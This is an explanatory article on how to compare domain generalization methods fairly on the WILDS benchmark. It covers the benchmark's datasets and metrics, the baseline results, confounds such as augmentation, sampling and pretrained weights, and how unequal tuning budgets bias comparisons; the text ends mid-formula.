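# Comparing domain generalization methods fairly on the WILDS benchmark

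## What WILDS contains and how methods are compared on it

WILDS is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, for machine-learning models that must work on data unlike their training data. For example, a model that classifies tissue slides well at the hospitals where it was trained may do badly at another hospital, where the laboratory stains tissue a little differently. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which these shifts arise naturally, fixes how each one is split into training and test data, and tests four training methods on them. The aim is to find which methods produce models that perform well despite such shifts, but the results depend a good deal on how one runs the comparison.

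### One dataset in detail: Camelyon17

The Camelyon17 dataset has 455,954 small images, or patches, from 50 scanned slides of lymph-node tissue. The slides come from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, ten from each hospital. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels, and the model has to predict whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Half the patches in each split have tumour in that central area, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

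A domain is a group of examples from one source, in this case a hospital. Three hospitals supply the training set of 302,436 patches. The fourth supplies a validation set of 34,904 patches, which researchers use to choose between models. The fifth supplies the test set of 85,054 patches, which they should use only once, at the end. Researchers also hold out 33,560 patches from the training hospitals to check how the model performs on new patches from hospitals it was trained on.

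Data from the training domains are in-distribution (ID), while data from a shifted distribution, usually other domains, are out-of-distribution (OOD). The fourth hospital is therefore an OOD validation set, which is labelled data from domains in neither the training set nor the test set.

With ordinary training, Koh and colleagues got 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. To check whether the test hospital's slides were just harder, they moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so about twelve points of the drop, and probably more, come from the model never having seen that hospital. This result covers only one hospital, which they picked because its patches looked the most distinctive.

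### Two kinds of shift

Give each domain $d$ its own distribution $P_d$ over examples. The training data are a mixture of these distributions and so are the test data, but with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

In domain generalization, the training and test data share no domains, so every hospital, camera or user in the test data is new. The usual aim is a low average error on these new domains.

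In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions, and the usual aim is low error on the domain where the model does worst. CivilComments is the WILDS dataset with only this kind of shift. Its task is to flag toxic online comments without treating the mere mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. Ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average, but only 57.4% on toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam.

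Four of the ten datasets combine both types of shift. In FMoW, the model trains on satellite images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onward. Its score is its accuracy in the worst of five world regions, all of which appear in training. The combination matters more than either shift alone. On held-out images from before 2013, ordinary training scored 69.1% in Africa and 61.4% in the Americas. On the later images, accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa and 55.7% in the Americas, so comparing regions only on the earlier images would have missed the problem in Africa.

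### The ten datasets, their splits and their metrics

The counts below are numbers of domains in the training, OOD validation and test sets, except where the table gives comments or years.

| Dataset | Task | Domain | Training / validation / test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photo | Camera trap | 243 / 32 / 48 | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue patch | Hospital | 3 / 1 / 1 | Average accuracy |
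| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells in an image | Experimental batch | 33 / 4 / 14 | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 128 biological activities of a molecule | Scaffold (cluster of similar structures) | 44,930 / 31,361 / 43,793 | Average precision, averaged over activities |
| GlobalWheat | Boxes around wheat heads | Image acquisition session | 18 / 8 / 21 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
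| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Demographic group mentioned | 269,038 / 45,180 / 133,782 comments | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | Year and world region | 2002–2013 / 2013–2016 / 2016–2018 | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Asset wealth from a satellite image | Country, urban or rural | 13–14 / 4–5 / 4–5 countries | Worse of urban and rural correlation |
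| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewer | 1,252 / 1,334 / 1,334 | 10th-percentile accuracy |
| Py150 | Next token of Python code | Code repository | 5,477 / 261 / 2,471 | Accuracy on class and method names |

(For Amazon, the main text of the paper gives 5,008 training reviewers and the appendix 1,252. The smaller figure fits the paper's own average of 196 training reviews per reviewer.)

Average accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right. It would be a poor metric for iWildCam, where 34% of the photos show no animal and the species that ecologists most want to count are rare. Macro F1 instead computes an F1 score for each species and averages the scores with equal weight, so a rare species counts as much as the "empty" class. The F1 score of a species is $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ (precision) is the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct and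 $r$ (recall) is the share of photos of that species that the model identifies.

Worst-group and worst-region accuracy are the lowest accuracy in any group or region. CivilComments has 16 groups, the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. The two kinds of comment are scored separately because a good overall score for an identity could hide frequent flagging of harmless comments about it. For Amazon, the 10th-percentile metric ranks reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and reports the accuracy for the reviewer a tenth of the way up from the bottom. Ordinary training scored 53.8% on this metric, compared with 71.9% on average. Chance would produce some spread between reviewers, but Koh and colleagues calculated that chance alone would lower the 10th percentile only to 65.4%.

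The remaining metrics are conventional in their fields. Average precision measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones, which suits a dataset where only 1.4% of the labels are positive. Detection accuracy is the number of wheat heads correctly detected divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

To be included in WILDS, each of the ten datasets had to have a shift that substantially lowered the performance of ordinarily trained models. Koh and colleagues examined several others, including Yelp reviews and photographs from a driving dataset, but left them out because performance barely dropped. Because of this selection, WILDS cannot be used to estimate how common harmful shifts are.

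### Four training methods

The model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is its loss on one example, which is large when the prediction is bad. Domain $d$ has $n_d$ of the $n$ training examples, and $R_d(\theta)$ is the average loss over those $n_d$ examples.

**ERM**, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training. It minimizes the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)=\min_\theta\sum_d\frac{n_d}{n}R_d(\theta).$$

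The right-hand form shows that larger domains count for more in ERM and that the domain labels have no other influence. ERM already has hyperparameters, which the experimenter sets before training: the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Each of the other methods adds at least one more.

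**CORAL**, short for correlation alignment, tries to make the domains look alike inside the network. Let $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ be the mean and the covariance matrix of the features of domain $d$, where features are the activations of the network's last layer before the prediction. Up to constant factors that vary between implementations, CORAL solves

$$\min_\theta\ \bar R(\theta)+\lambda\cdot\underset{d\neq e}{\text{average}}\left(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_e\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_e\rVert_F^2\right),$$

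where $\bar R$ is the average of the $R_d$ with equal weight for each domain, the average in the penalty runs over pairs of training domains, and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. If the features no longer carry the difference between one hospital's stain and another's, the classifier cannot lean on it. The new hyperparameter is the penalty weight $\lambda$. At zero, CORAL is ERM with equally weighted domains. Set it too high and the network may erase differences that matter, such as the fact that one camera really does see more impala than another. Sun and Saenko proposed the method in 2016 for a different problem, in which unlabelled data from the test domain are available during training.

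**IRM**, invariant risk minimization, puts a weaker demand on the features. They may differ between domains, but the same classifier on top of them should be the best one for every domain. Solving that exactly is a nested optimization problem, so in practice researchers use an approximation from Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 paper on the method:

$$\min_\theta\ \bar R(\theta)+\lambda\cdot\underset{d}{\text{average}}\left\lVert\nabla_w R_d(w\cdot f_\theta)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2.$$

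Here $w$ is a dummy number that multiplies the model's outputs. If any domain could lower its loss by scaling the outputs up or down, its gradient at $w=1$ is nonzero and the penalty is positive. Otherwise the penalty is zero. The added hyperparameter is again $\lambda$.

**Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimization over groups) drops the average altogether and minimizes the loss of the worst training domain:

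$$\min_\theta\max_d R_d(\theta).$$

Switching from one worst domain to the next would make training erratic, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_d$ for each domain. At each step it multiplies $q_d$ by $e^{\eta R_d(\theta)}$, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss $\sum_d q_dR_d(\theta)$. The step size $\eta$, an added hyperparameter, controls how quickly domains with a high loss gain weight. The method fits subpopulation shift directly, but its use for domain generalization is less certain because it assumes that a model that performs well at every training hospital will also perform well at a new one.

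### From a training run to a number in the table

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters. For ERM on Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues tried three learning rates with three regularization strengths, which makes nine configurations. A trial is one training run of one configuration during this search. A method's tuning budget is the limit on the search for its configuration, measured in trials or in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). Wall-clock time is the elapsed time of a run on stated hardware. A budget can look very different depending on the unit, because a slow method may use few trials but many hours.

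Each run lasted five epochs and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, after each one, so the nine runs yield 45 candidate models. A selection rule uses validation scores to choose one configuration from these candidates. The 2021 rule used early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best OOD validation score in each run instead of the last one. It then chose the configuration whose best checkpoint scored highest. On Camelyon17, the validation scores came from the fourth hospital, and the rule chose a learning rate of 0.001 and a regularization strength of 0.01. CORAL and IRM used the settings found for ERM, with a further search over $\lambda$ only.

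No step so far has used data from the fifth hospital. Using its labels to pick the configuration or the checkpoint would be oracle selection. This can serve as a diagnostic of how good a method could be with perfect choices, but nobody deploying a model at a new hospital has that hospital's labels, and Koh and colleagues ask developers to keep the test sets for the final evaluation.

After choosing a configuration, researchers train it several times. Each run, called a replicate, uses a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, or a different fold, which is a different division of the data. Researchers train three replicates for most WILDS datasets and five for CivilComments. They train ten for Camelyon17 because its results vary so much between seeds, and for PovertyMap they use five folds with different countries in each. They then evaluate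 every replicate on the test set, and the table shows the mean with the standard deviation in brackets. For example, the entry for ERM on Camelyon17 is 70.3 (6.4).

The number in brackets measures how much single runs vary. The mean of ten runs varies less, with a standard error of $6.4/\sqrt{10}\approx2.0$. For PovertyMap, the number in brackets also includes differences in difficulty between countries, which affect all methods alike and make the differences between methods look noisier than they are.

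### The 2021 baseline results

Koh and colleagues published these OOD test scores at ICML in 2021. Higher scores are better, and the metrics are the same as in the earlier table.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
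| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

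ERM has the highest mean on eight of the ten datasets, a discouraging result for methods designed to beat it under shift. The two exceptions need careful interpretation. The dashes appear because CORAL and IRM do not carry over easily to object detection.

On iWildCam, CORAL leads by 1.8 points over three seeds. That may well be a real gain, though a modest one.

On CivilComments, Group DRO scores 70.0 and ERM scores 56.0, but rebalancing the two classes achieves nearly all of that gain. Toxic comments are a minority of the dataset, and Koh and colleagues also trained an ERM model that saw toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, with no demographic information or special objective. It scored 69.2. The gains of CORAL and IRM have the same source, since the implementations of both sampled equally from each group. The four columns alone therefore don't show whether a gain comes from the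 objective or from the sampling.

Some of ERM's wins are also small. Each Amazon test reviewer has exactly 75 reviews, so accuracy per reviewer changes in steps of 1.33 points. ERM's 53.8 matches the average of two seeds with 40 correct reviews at the 10th percentile and one seed with 41, while Group DRO's 53.3 matches 40 in all three. The gap between them is therefore one review in one run. On Camelyon17, Group DRO trails ERM by 1.9 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 3). IRM's failures on RxRx1 and iWildCam, by contrast, are far too large to be seed noise. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect a bias in how the standard code estimates the penalty from small domains.

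### The benchmark and its leaderboard in 2026

The 2021 scores come from networks such as ResNet-50 for photographs and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text, and should not be read as the best possible in 2026. As of July 2026, the WILDS home page presents version 2.0, which adds unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but leaves the labelled data and metrics unchanged. A new result can therefore be compared with one from 2021 if the method uses only the labelled data. Methods that also learn from the unlabelled data have more information to work with, so they should be compared with each other.

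A free Python package downloads the data, applies the official splits and computes the metrics, so groups that use it won't accidentally test on different data. Results go to a public leaderboard, which Stanford AI Lab set up to track the state of the art in algorithms for learning robust models. Its main track is for training algorithms, and Koh and colleagues encourage entrants in this track to keep each dataset's default network and add no outside data. Other approaches, such as new architectures or extra pre-training, go on a separate board. Camelyon17 has its own division because anyone who knows that hospitals differ mainly in their stains can randomly recolour the training images. Doing so may be medically useful, but the results are little evidence of how well general-purpose algorithms work. Entrants report results from ten random seeds for Camelyon17 and three for most other datasets.

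The WILDS rules don't limit how many configurations an entrant may try or how long training may take, and they let entrants make their own choices using the validation set.

### How such a table can mislead

Unequal tuning is the most familiar problem. Suppose researchers try forty configurations of a new method but copy the ERM row from 2021, which was tuned over nine. Some of those forty will have a better learning rate for the task, which might have helped ERM just as much. The difference in the table is then partly due to the extra tuning. If anything, the 2021 comparison favors ERM, since the other methods used settings picked for ERM.

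Methods can use different amounts of compute even when the number of trials is the same. CORAL has to compare feature statistics between domains at every step, and other methods train several networks or run extra passes over the data. These methods therefore take longer than ERM for the same number of epochs, and with equal time ERM could have been trained for longer or tuned over more configurations. Equal epochs can also disadvantage a method that needs more training than it got. On OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL and IRM reached an average precision of only 20.0% and 15.9% on their own training data, against 36.1% for ERM. Koh and colleagues attribute this underfitting to the methods' penalties, which is plausible, but the scores alone do not rule out that a longer run would have helped.

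Selection on held-out domains is a subtler problem because it can go wrong even when everyone follows the rules. The validation domains may represent the test domains poorly. On Camelyon17's validation hospital, CORAL and IRM both averaged 86.2%, ahead of ERM at 84.9%. At the test hospital, ERM scored 70.3%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. Someone choosing by validation accuracy would have preferred CORAL or IRM to ERM and lost six to eleven points at the test hospital.

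## Deciding what must be identical across methods

A model's score at the Camelyon17 test hospital depends not only on the training method but also on the network, its starting weights, any random changes to the training images, the way the code fills each minibatch (the small group of examples used for one update) and the labelled data. If a new method differs from ERM in one of these as well as in its objective, nobody can tell from the two scores which difference produced the gain.

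### Networks and batch sizes

Architecture is the easiest of these to hold fixed, because WILDS supplies a default network for every dataset. Holding it fixed matters because, as Koh and colleagues note, ID and OOD performance often rise together across architectures. A better network can therefore raise the OOD score without being any less affected by the shift, so they ask developers to report both scores.

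Batch size gets less attention. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the WILDS 2.0 paper, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) kept the default networks but increased the batch size from 32 to 168 on Camelyon17 and from 32 to 4,096 on OGB-MolPCBA. They also changed the learning-rate search and the number of epochs. With these changes, ERM without augmentation rose from 27.2% to 28.3% on OGB-MolPCBA and from 0.45 to 0.50 on PovertyMap.

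A new method that reached 0.48 on PovertyMap in the newer setup would score above the old ERM figure but below the new one. So anyone testing a method needs to rerun ERM in the same setup, even if the data and metrics haven't changed.

Some differences remained within the 2.0 experiments. Most methods that learned from unlabelled data used an effective batch four times as large as ERM's. Several of the networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch. For CORAL, those batches mixed labelled and unlabelled images, while ERM's had only labelled ones. Sagawa and colleagues don't measure how much this affected the results.

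### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means changing the training images at random in ways that should leave the label correct. Sagawa and colleagues flipped images horizontally, applied two random operations from a list that includes rotation, contrast and colour changes, and blanked out part of each image. On Camelyon17, this raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% with the same objective and data. The gain is more than three standard errors over ten seeds.

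A gain this large probably depends on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues point out that random colour changes resemble the differences in staining between hospitals. Augmentation added only 1.6 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on FMoW, and on PovertyMap ERM's score fell from 0.50 to 0.49.

Now suppose someone proposes CORAL as a new method, trains it with this augmentation, and compares it with ERM without any. CORAL scored 77.9% on Camelyon17 in the 2.0 experiments, where it also used unlabelled slides from the test hospital. That is 7.1 points above plain ERM and more than two standard errors, so it would pass for a real improvement. Against ERM with the same augmentation, CORAL is 4.1 points behind. (That deficit could be seed noise, but the improvement has gone.)

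Giving every method the same augmentation can also help the newer methods. Pseudo-Label, a 2013 method in which the model labels unlabelled images and then trains on those labels, originally had no augmentation, but Sagawa and colleagues added it. They tested the effect on DomainNet, a collection of object pictures in several styles, by training on labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches and testing on other sketches. With strong augmentation of the labelled photographs, Pseudo-Label scored 36.1%. With only random flips, it scored 32.0%, which is lower than ERM scored without augmentation (34.9%).

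### When the augmentation is the method

There are good reasons not to require identical augmentation. In FixMatch, for example, the model labels a lightly altered image and then trains to give the same label to a heavily altered version, so little of the method would remain without the alterations. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran FixMatch only on image datasets where they had defined suitable augmentations, and left out text and molecules. Also, a hospital choosing a model cares how accurate it is and has no reason to mind whether the accuracy came from the loss function or from recoloured slides.

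So a method should be free to bring its own augmentation, as long as ERM gets it too. Write $S(m,a)$ for the score of method $m$ with augmentation $a$, and let $0$ stand for no augmentation. The full gain of a new method $M$ with augmentation $A$ then splits in two:

$$S(M,A)-S(\text{ERM},0)=\big[S(\text{ERM},A)-S(\text{ERM},0)\big]+\big[S(M,A)-S(\text{ERM},A)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of augmentation on ordinary training, and the second is the additional effect of the method. Noisy Student, which repeatedly trains a new model on labels from the previous one, scored 86.7% on Camelyon17. Of its 15.9-point gain, 11.2 points come from augmentation and 4.7 from the rest of the method, including its use of unlabelled slides. The 4.7-point gain is about two standard errors, so it is much less certain than the full gain would suggest.

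A fourth run, $S(M,0)$, is useful where the method can work without $A$, because the two effects may not add up. On DomainNet, strong augmentation raised ERM's score by 1.0 point and Pseudo-Label's by 4.1, though the comparison isn't exact because Pseudo-Label's weaker setting still included flips. Pseudo-Label scored 0.2 points above ERM when both used strong augmentation, but 2.9 points below it when neither did. Putting all four scores in the table lets readers see how much Pseudo-Label's standing against ERM depends on the augmentation.

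SwAV's gain on Camelyon17 is hard to attribute because one of these runs is missing. SwAV pretrains a network on unlabelled images by teaching it to group altered versions of the same image, and it reached 91.4% accuracy, 9.4 points above augmented ERM. It used the same augmentation as the other methods in the final training on labelled slides, but its own during pretraining, including random cropping, greyscale conversion and blurring. Sagawa and colleagues report no ERM run with those alterations, so the 9.4 points could come from the pretraining task, the greyscale images or the unlabelled slides from the test hospital.

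If the augmentation is the contribution, the comparison should instead fix ERM as the training method and vary the augmentation.

### Minibatch sampling

Sampling is easier to overlook because the code often sets it by default. WILDS's *Get started* describes two training data loaders. The standard loader, which ERM uses, shuffles all examples. The group loader picks some groups, each with equal probability by default, and takes the same number of examples from each. If one group has 90% of the examples and another has 10%, a standard batch of 16 contains an average of 1.6 examples from the small group, while a group-loaded batch contains eight.

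A small group's errors therefore count for more, whatever penalty the method then adds.

The WILDS 2.0 experiments support Koh and colleagues' view that balanced sampling, rather than the penalties, improved the results of CORAL and IRM on CivilComments in 2021. ERM trained with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments scored 66.6%, close to CORAL's 65.6% and IRM's 66.3%, without any penalty for differences between demographic groups. Batch size and tuning had also changed since 2021, so this isn't a perfect control, but the class-balanced ERM from the original experiments did even better.

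For any method with a penalty weight $\lambda$, a cleaner control is to run the method's own code with $\lambda=0$. This removes the penalty but keeps the loader, the batch size and everything else the same. If the score hardly changes, the penalty contributed little to it. Researchers can also keep the penalty and turn off equal sampling, using a setting in the group loader.

### Labelled data

Extra labels can outweigh any difference between methods. For some datasets, Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of images they otherwise treated as unlabelled, and in one comparison they added those labelled images to ERM's training data. The images came from the test period for FMoW and from additional camera traps for iWildCam, but never from the test set. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW rose from 34.8% to 58.7%, while the best method without those labels reached 37.8%. On iWildCam, macro F1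 rose from 32.2 to 44.0.

Where the labels come from can matter more than how many there are. On Amazon, ERM scored 54.2%. Adding 268,761 labelled reviews by the test reviewers, none of them in the test set, raised this to 56.4%. When Sagawa and colleagues instead added 2.9 million reviews by other people, ERM scored only 54.7%.

Entrants shouldn't add the validation data to the training set after tuning, although this would be harmless in many other settings. On Camelyon17, the model would then train on data from four hospitals while its competitors trained on three.

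### Pretrained weights

Networks rarely start from random weights. The default models for iWildCam, FMoW and GlobalWheat start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the text models start from a pretrained DistilBERT. Camelyon17's network, however, starts from random weights. All methods in a comparison should start from the same weights, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this is not enough, because if ImageNet resembles the test domain, the pretrained weights leak information about a domain the model is not supposed to have seen.

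Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using a pretrained network: linear probing, which trains only the last layer, and fine-tuning, which updates the whole network. Fine-tuning can learn much more from the training domains, so it should do better if the model's success comes from those domains. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the two were nearly equal when the test domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%). When it was sketches, linear probing scored only 45.9%, against 77.1% for fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also measured how far each domain's images were from ImageNet, and linear probing mostly did better on the closer ones.

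Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or, if the dataset is too small for that, from self-supervised weights, which a network learns from images without category labels. With MoCo-v2, one such set of weights, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on OfficeHome and linear probing scored 43.4%, which they take as a sign of less leakage.

Two points weaken that inference. First, with another set of self-supervised weights, SimCLR-v2, linear probing scored 7.5% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning scored 53.8%. Much of the fine-tuned score presumably rests on what the network learned in pretraining, so poor linear probing may only mean that the features are in a form a linear classifier can hardly use. Second, the original result can be explained without a leak. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kumar and others in which fine-tuning distorts good pretrained features and so does worse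 under a strong shift.

Their worry about fairness still holds despite these objections. Two methods with identical starting weights may differ in how well they preserve the pretrained features, and the one that preserves them better will score higher on a test on photographs, even if it learned less from the training domains.

To see whether this affects rankings, Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms with self-supervised weights, using a ResNet-50 and a larger, newer network, ViT-B/16. The table gives each algorithm's average accuracy over five image datasets, minus ERM's average with the same weights.

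| Algorithm | Main idea | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | Seek flat regions of the loss | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | Match feature means and covariances | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Fishr | Match gradient variances | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SagNet | Ignore image style | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | Train on blends of examples | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
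| RSC | Mute the most predictive features | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Group DRO | Minimize the worst domain's loss | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| IRM | Make one classifier fit all domains | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMD | Match feature distributions | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 |

SWAD ranks first regardless of the starting weights. RSC rises from seventh to second on both new leaderboards, though on the second leaderboard it leads ERM by only 0.2 points. Fishr falls from third to eighth with MoCo-v2, but six of the ten algorithms on that leaderboard are within one point of each other.

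The protocol also changed along with the starting weights. Yu and colleagues took the older scores from earlier papers and from the leaderboard of DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. For the new runs, they halved the number of trials, tested on two domains at a time in two of the datasets to guard against oracle selection, and changed MMD's search range because its training loss did not decrease. MMD's rise from tenth to fifth may be due as much to the new range as to the new weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, they would have had to rerun the supervised column under the new protocol.

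They also compared each leaderboard with one for models trained from random weights. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised weights and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two self-supervised sets. This pattern fits their argument, but none of the three correlations is significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.65 with ten algorithms.

For WILDS, the concern about ImageNet is probably greatest on iWildCam, since both contain many animal photographs. The closest evidence comes from Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset, where Yu and colleagues report that linear probing beat fine-tuning at only one of the four locations. This result doesn't suggest that ImageNet features account for most of the performance on such images.

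### Models pretrained on web data

The problem gets harder with models trained on a large part of the web. OpenAI, for example, trained CLIP on pictures and captions from the internet and tested it on tasks that included tissue slides and satellite images. All the WILDS datasets come from public sources, so a web-scale training set could contain images from the test domains, or even the test images. Unless someone can search that training set, nobody can be sure that a test domain is unseen.

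Yu and colleagues sensibly distinguish between building the most accurate model for a new hospital, which calls for the strongest pretrained weights available, and finding out which method learns best from several training domains, which calls for weights that reveal less about the test domain. A CLIP-based method that beats a 2021 ERM score may be an excellent choice for the hospital, but judging how well the method learns from the training domains requires a comparison with ERM fine-tuned from the same CLIP weights.

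### What leaderboard rules hold fixed

The separate WILDS leaderboards for training algorithms and for other approaches partly address this. Sagawa and colleagues also ask anyone who uses unlabelled data to state which kind they used.

MillionTrees, a more recent benchmark for detecting trees in aerial images, follows the format of WILDS. Its *Submissions* page divides entries into standard and non-standard. All entrants must report results for at least three random seeds and keep the test set out of training and model selection. For a standard entry, they must also choose hyperparameters on an official validation set, ID or OOD, and may not use that set for anything else, including retraining afterwards. They may not use additional labelled or unlabelled data. The model may not use batch statistics during evaluation, because a network that rescales its activations by the average of a batch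 of test images is adapting to the test domain.

These rules are stricter than the WILDS categories about unlabelled data, because using it is enough to make a MillionTrees entry non-standard. They are looser about the model because, unlike the main WILDS leaderboard, MillionTrees has no guideline about keeping a default network. It also has no rules on augmentation or minibatch sampling, and it is unclear whether ImageNet weights count as additional data, since MillionTrees supplies its own pretrained baselines. Two standard entries can therefore differ in nearly everything this section has covered except the labelled data, so the higher-scoring entry is the better complete system but may not have the better training method.

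The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), which inspired the design of WILDS, has a similar rule about validation labels. Under its *Rules for the Experimental Protocol*, entrants may use these labels for ordinary hyperparameter tuning but not as model input or for gradient-based search. The one exception is a dataset for predicting which researchers will collaborate in a given year, where entrants may train on the validation labels once they have fixed the hyperparameters.

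Disclosure is another approach. UNICORN, a medical-imaging challenge, states on its *Submission to leaderboards* page that every entrant must describe the preprocessing and name any foundation models (large pretrained models that entrants adapt to the tasks). A reader can then see that two entries started from different models, but finding out how much that mattered would require a rerun with the same one.

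## Giving every method the same tuning budget

Even when ERM and CORAL share a network, starting weights, augmentation and labelled data, researchers still have to choose a learning rate for each method and a penalty weight for CORAL. The method tested with more settings will usually score higher, even if it is no better.

### Why more trials raise a score

Take one method, draw $n$ configurations at random and train each of them once. Treat the validation scores $V_1,\dots,V_n$ as independent draws from one distribution, and let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single trial scores $v$ or less. The best of the $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all of them are, so

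$$P\big(\max_i V_i\le v\big)=F(v)^n.$$

Raising a number below one to a higher power makes it smaller, so a low best score becomes less likely with every extra trial. If $F$ has density $f$, the expected best score is

$$E\big[\max_i V_i\big]=\int v\,n\,F(v)^{n-1}f(v)\,dv.$$

If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu_V$ and standard deviation $\sigma_V$, the expected highest of $n$ scores is $\mu_V+c_n\sigma_V$, where $c_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

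| Trials $n$ | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier $c_n$ | 0 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 |

That is the gain in validation score, but results tables report test scores. Let $T$ be a configuration's test score averaged over seeds, with standard deviation $\sigma_T$ across configurations, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with the validation score. If the relation between the two is linear, the configuration with the best validation score has an expected test score of

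$$\mu_T+\rho\,c_n\,\sigma_T.$$

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across configurations and a correlation of 0.5 with validation scores. Then $\rho\sigma_T$ is 1, so each multiplier equals the gain in points. A method with 20 trials gains 1.87 points over its average configuration and a method with 3 trials gains 0.85, so the extra 17 trials add about one point. A method with 40 trials would gain about 0.7 points more than one with 9. For comparison, CORAL's lead over ERM on iWildCam in 2021 was 1.8 points.

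If validation and test scores were uncorrelated, extra trials would not improve the test score, and if the correlation were negative, they would lower it. The correlation may be negative on Camelyon17, where the 2021 ranking of four methods reversed between the validation and test hospitals, but four methods are too few to say much about configurations.

Real scores aren't normally distributed either. A bad learning rate can ruin a run, while good configurations tend to have similar scores near the maximum. The argument can also be made without assuming a particular distribution. The chance that $n$ trials include at least one of the best tenth of configurations is $1-0.9^n$, which is 27% for 3 trials, 65% for 10 and 88% for 20.

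Equal budgets remove the bias from unequal tuning, but the results of each search still vary by chance. In the example with 20 trials, if the scores are jointly normal, the winning configuration's test score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points from one search to the next. The difference between two methods, each tuned with one such search, therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Rerunning the winner with ten seeds doesn't measure this variation, because all ten runs use the same configuration.

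### Expected validation performance

Which method is better can depend on the tuning budget. Suppose method A's configurations average 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point, while method B's average 58.5% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 3 trials each, A's expected best is 60.8% and B's is 60.6%. With 20 trials each, A's expected best is 61.9% and B's is 63.2%. A is therefore the better choice for somebody who can run only three trials, but readers couldn't see this from a table with one number per method.

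*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting a curve of the expected best validation score against the number of trials, called expected validation performance. In one example, on classifying the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression outperformed a neural network for budgets of up to ten trials, after which the neural network was ahead.

The curve needs no training beyond the search itself. Sort the scores of the $B$ finished trials so that $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(B)}$, and use them in place of the unknown distribution. The estimate for a budget of $n$ trials is

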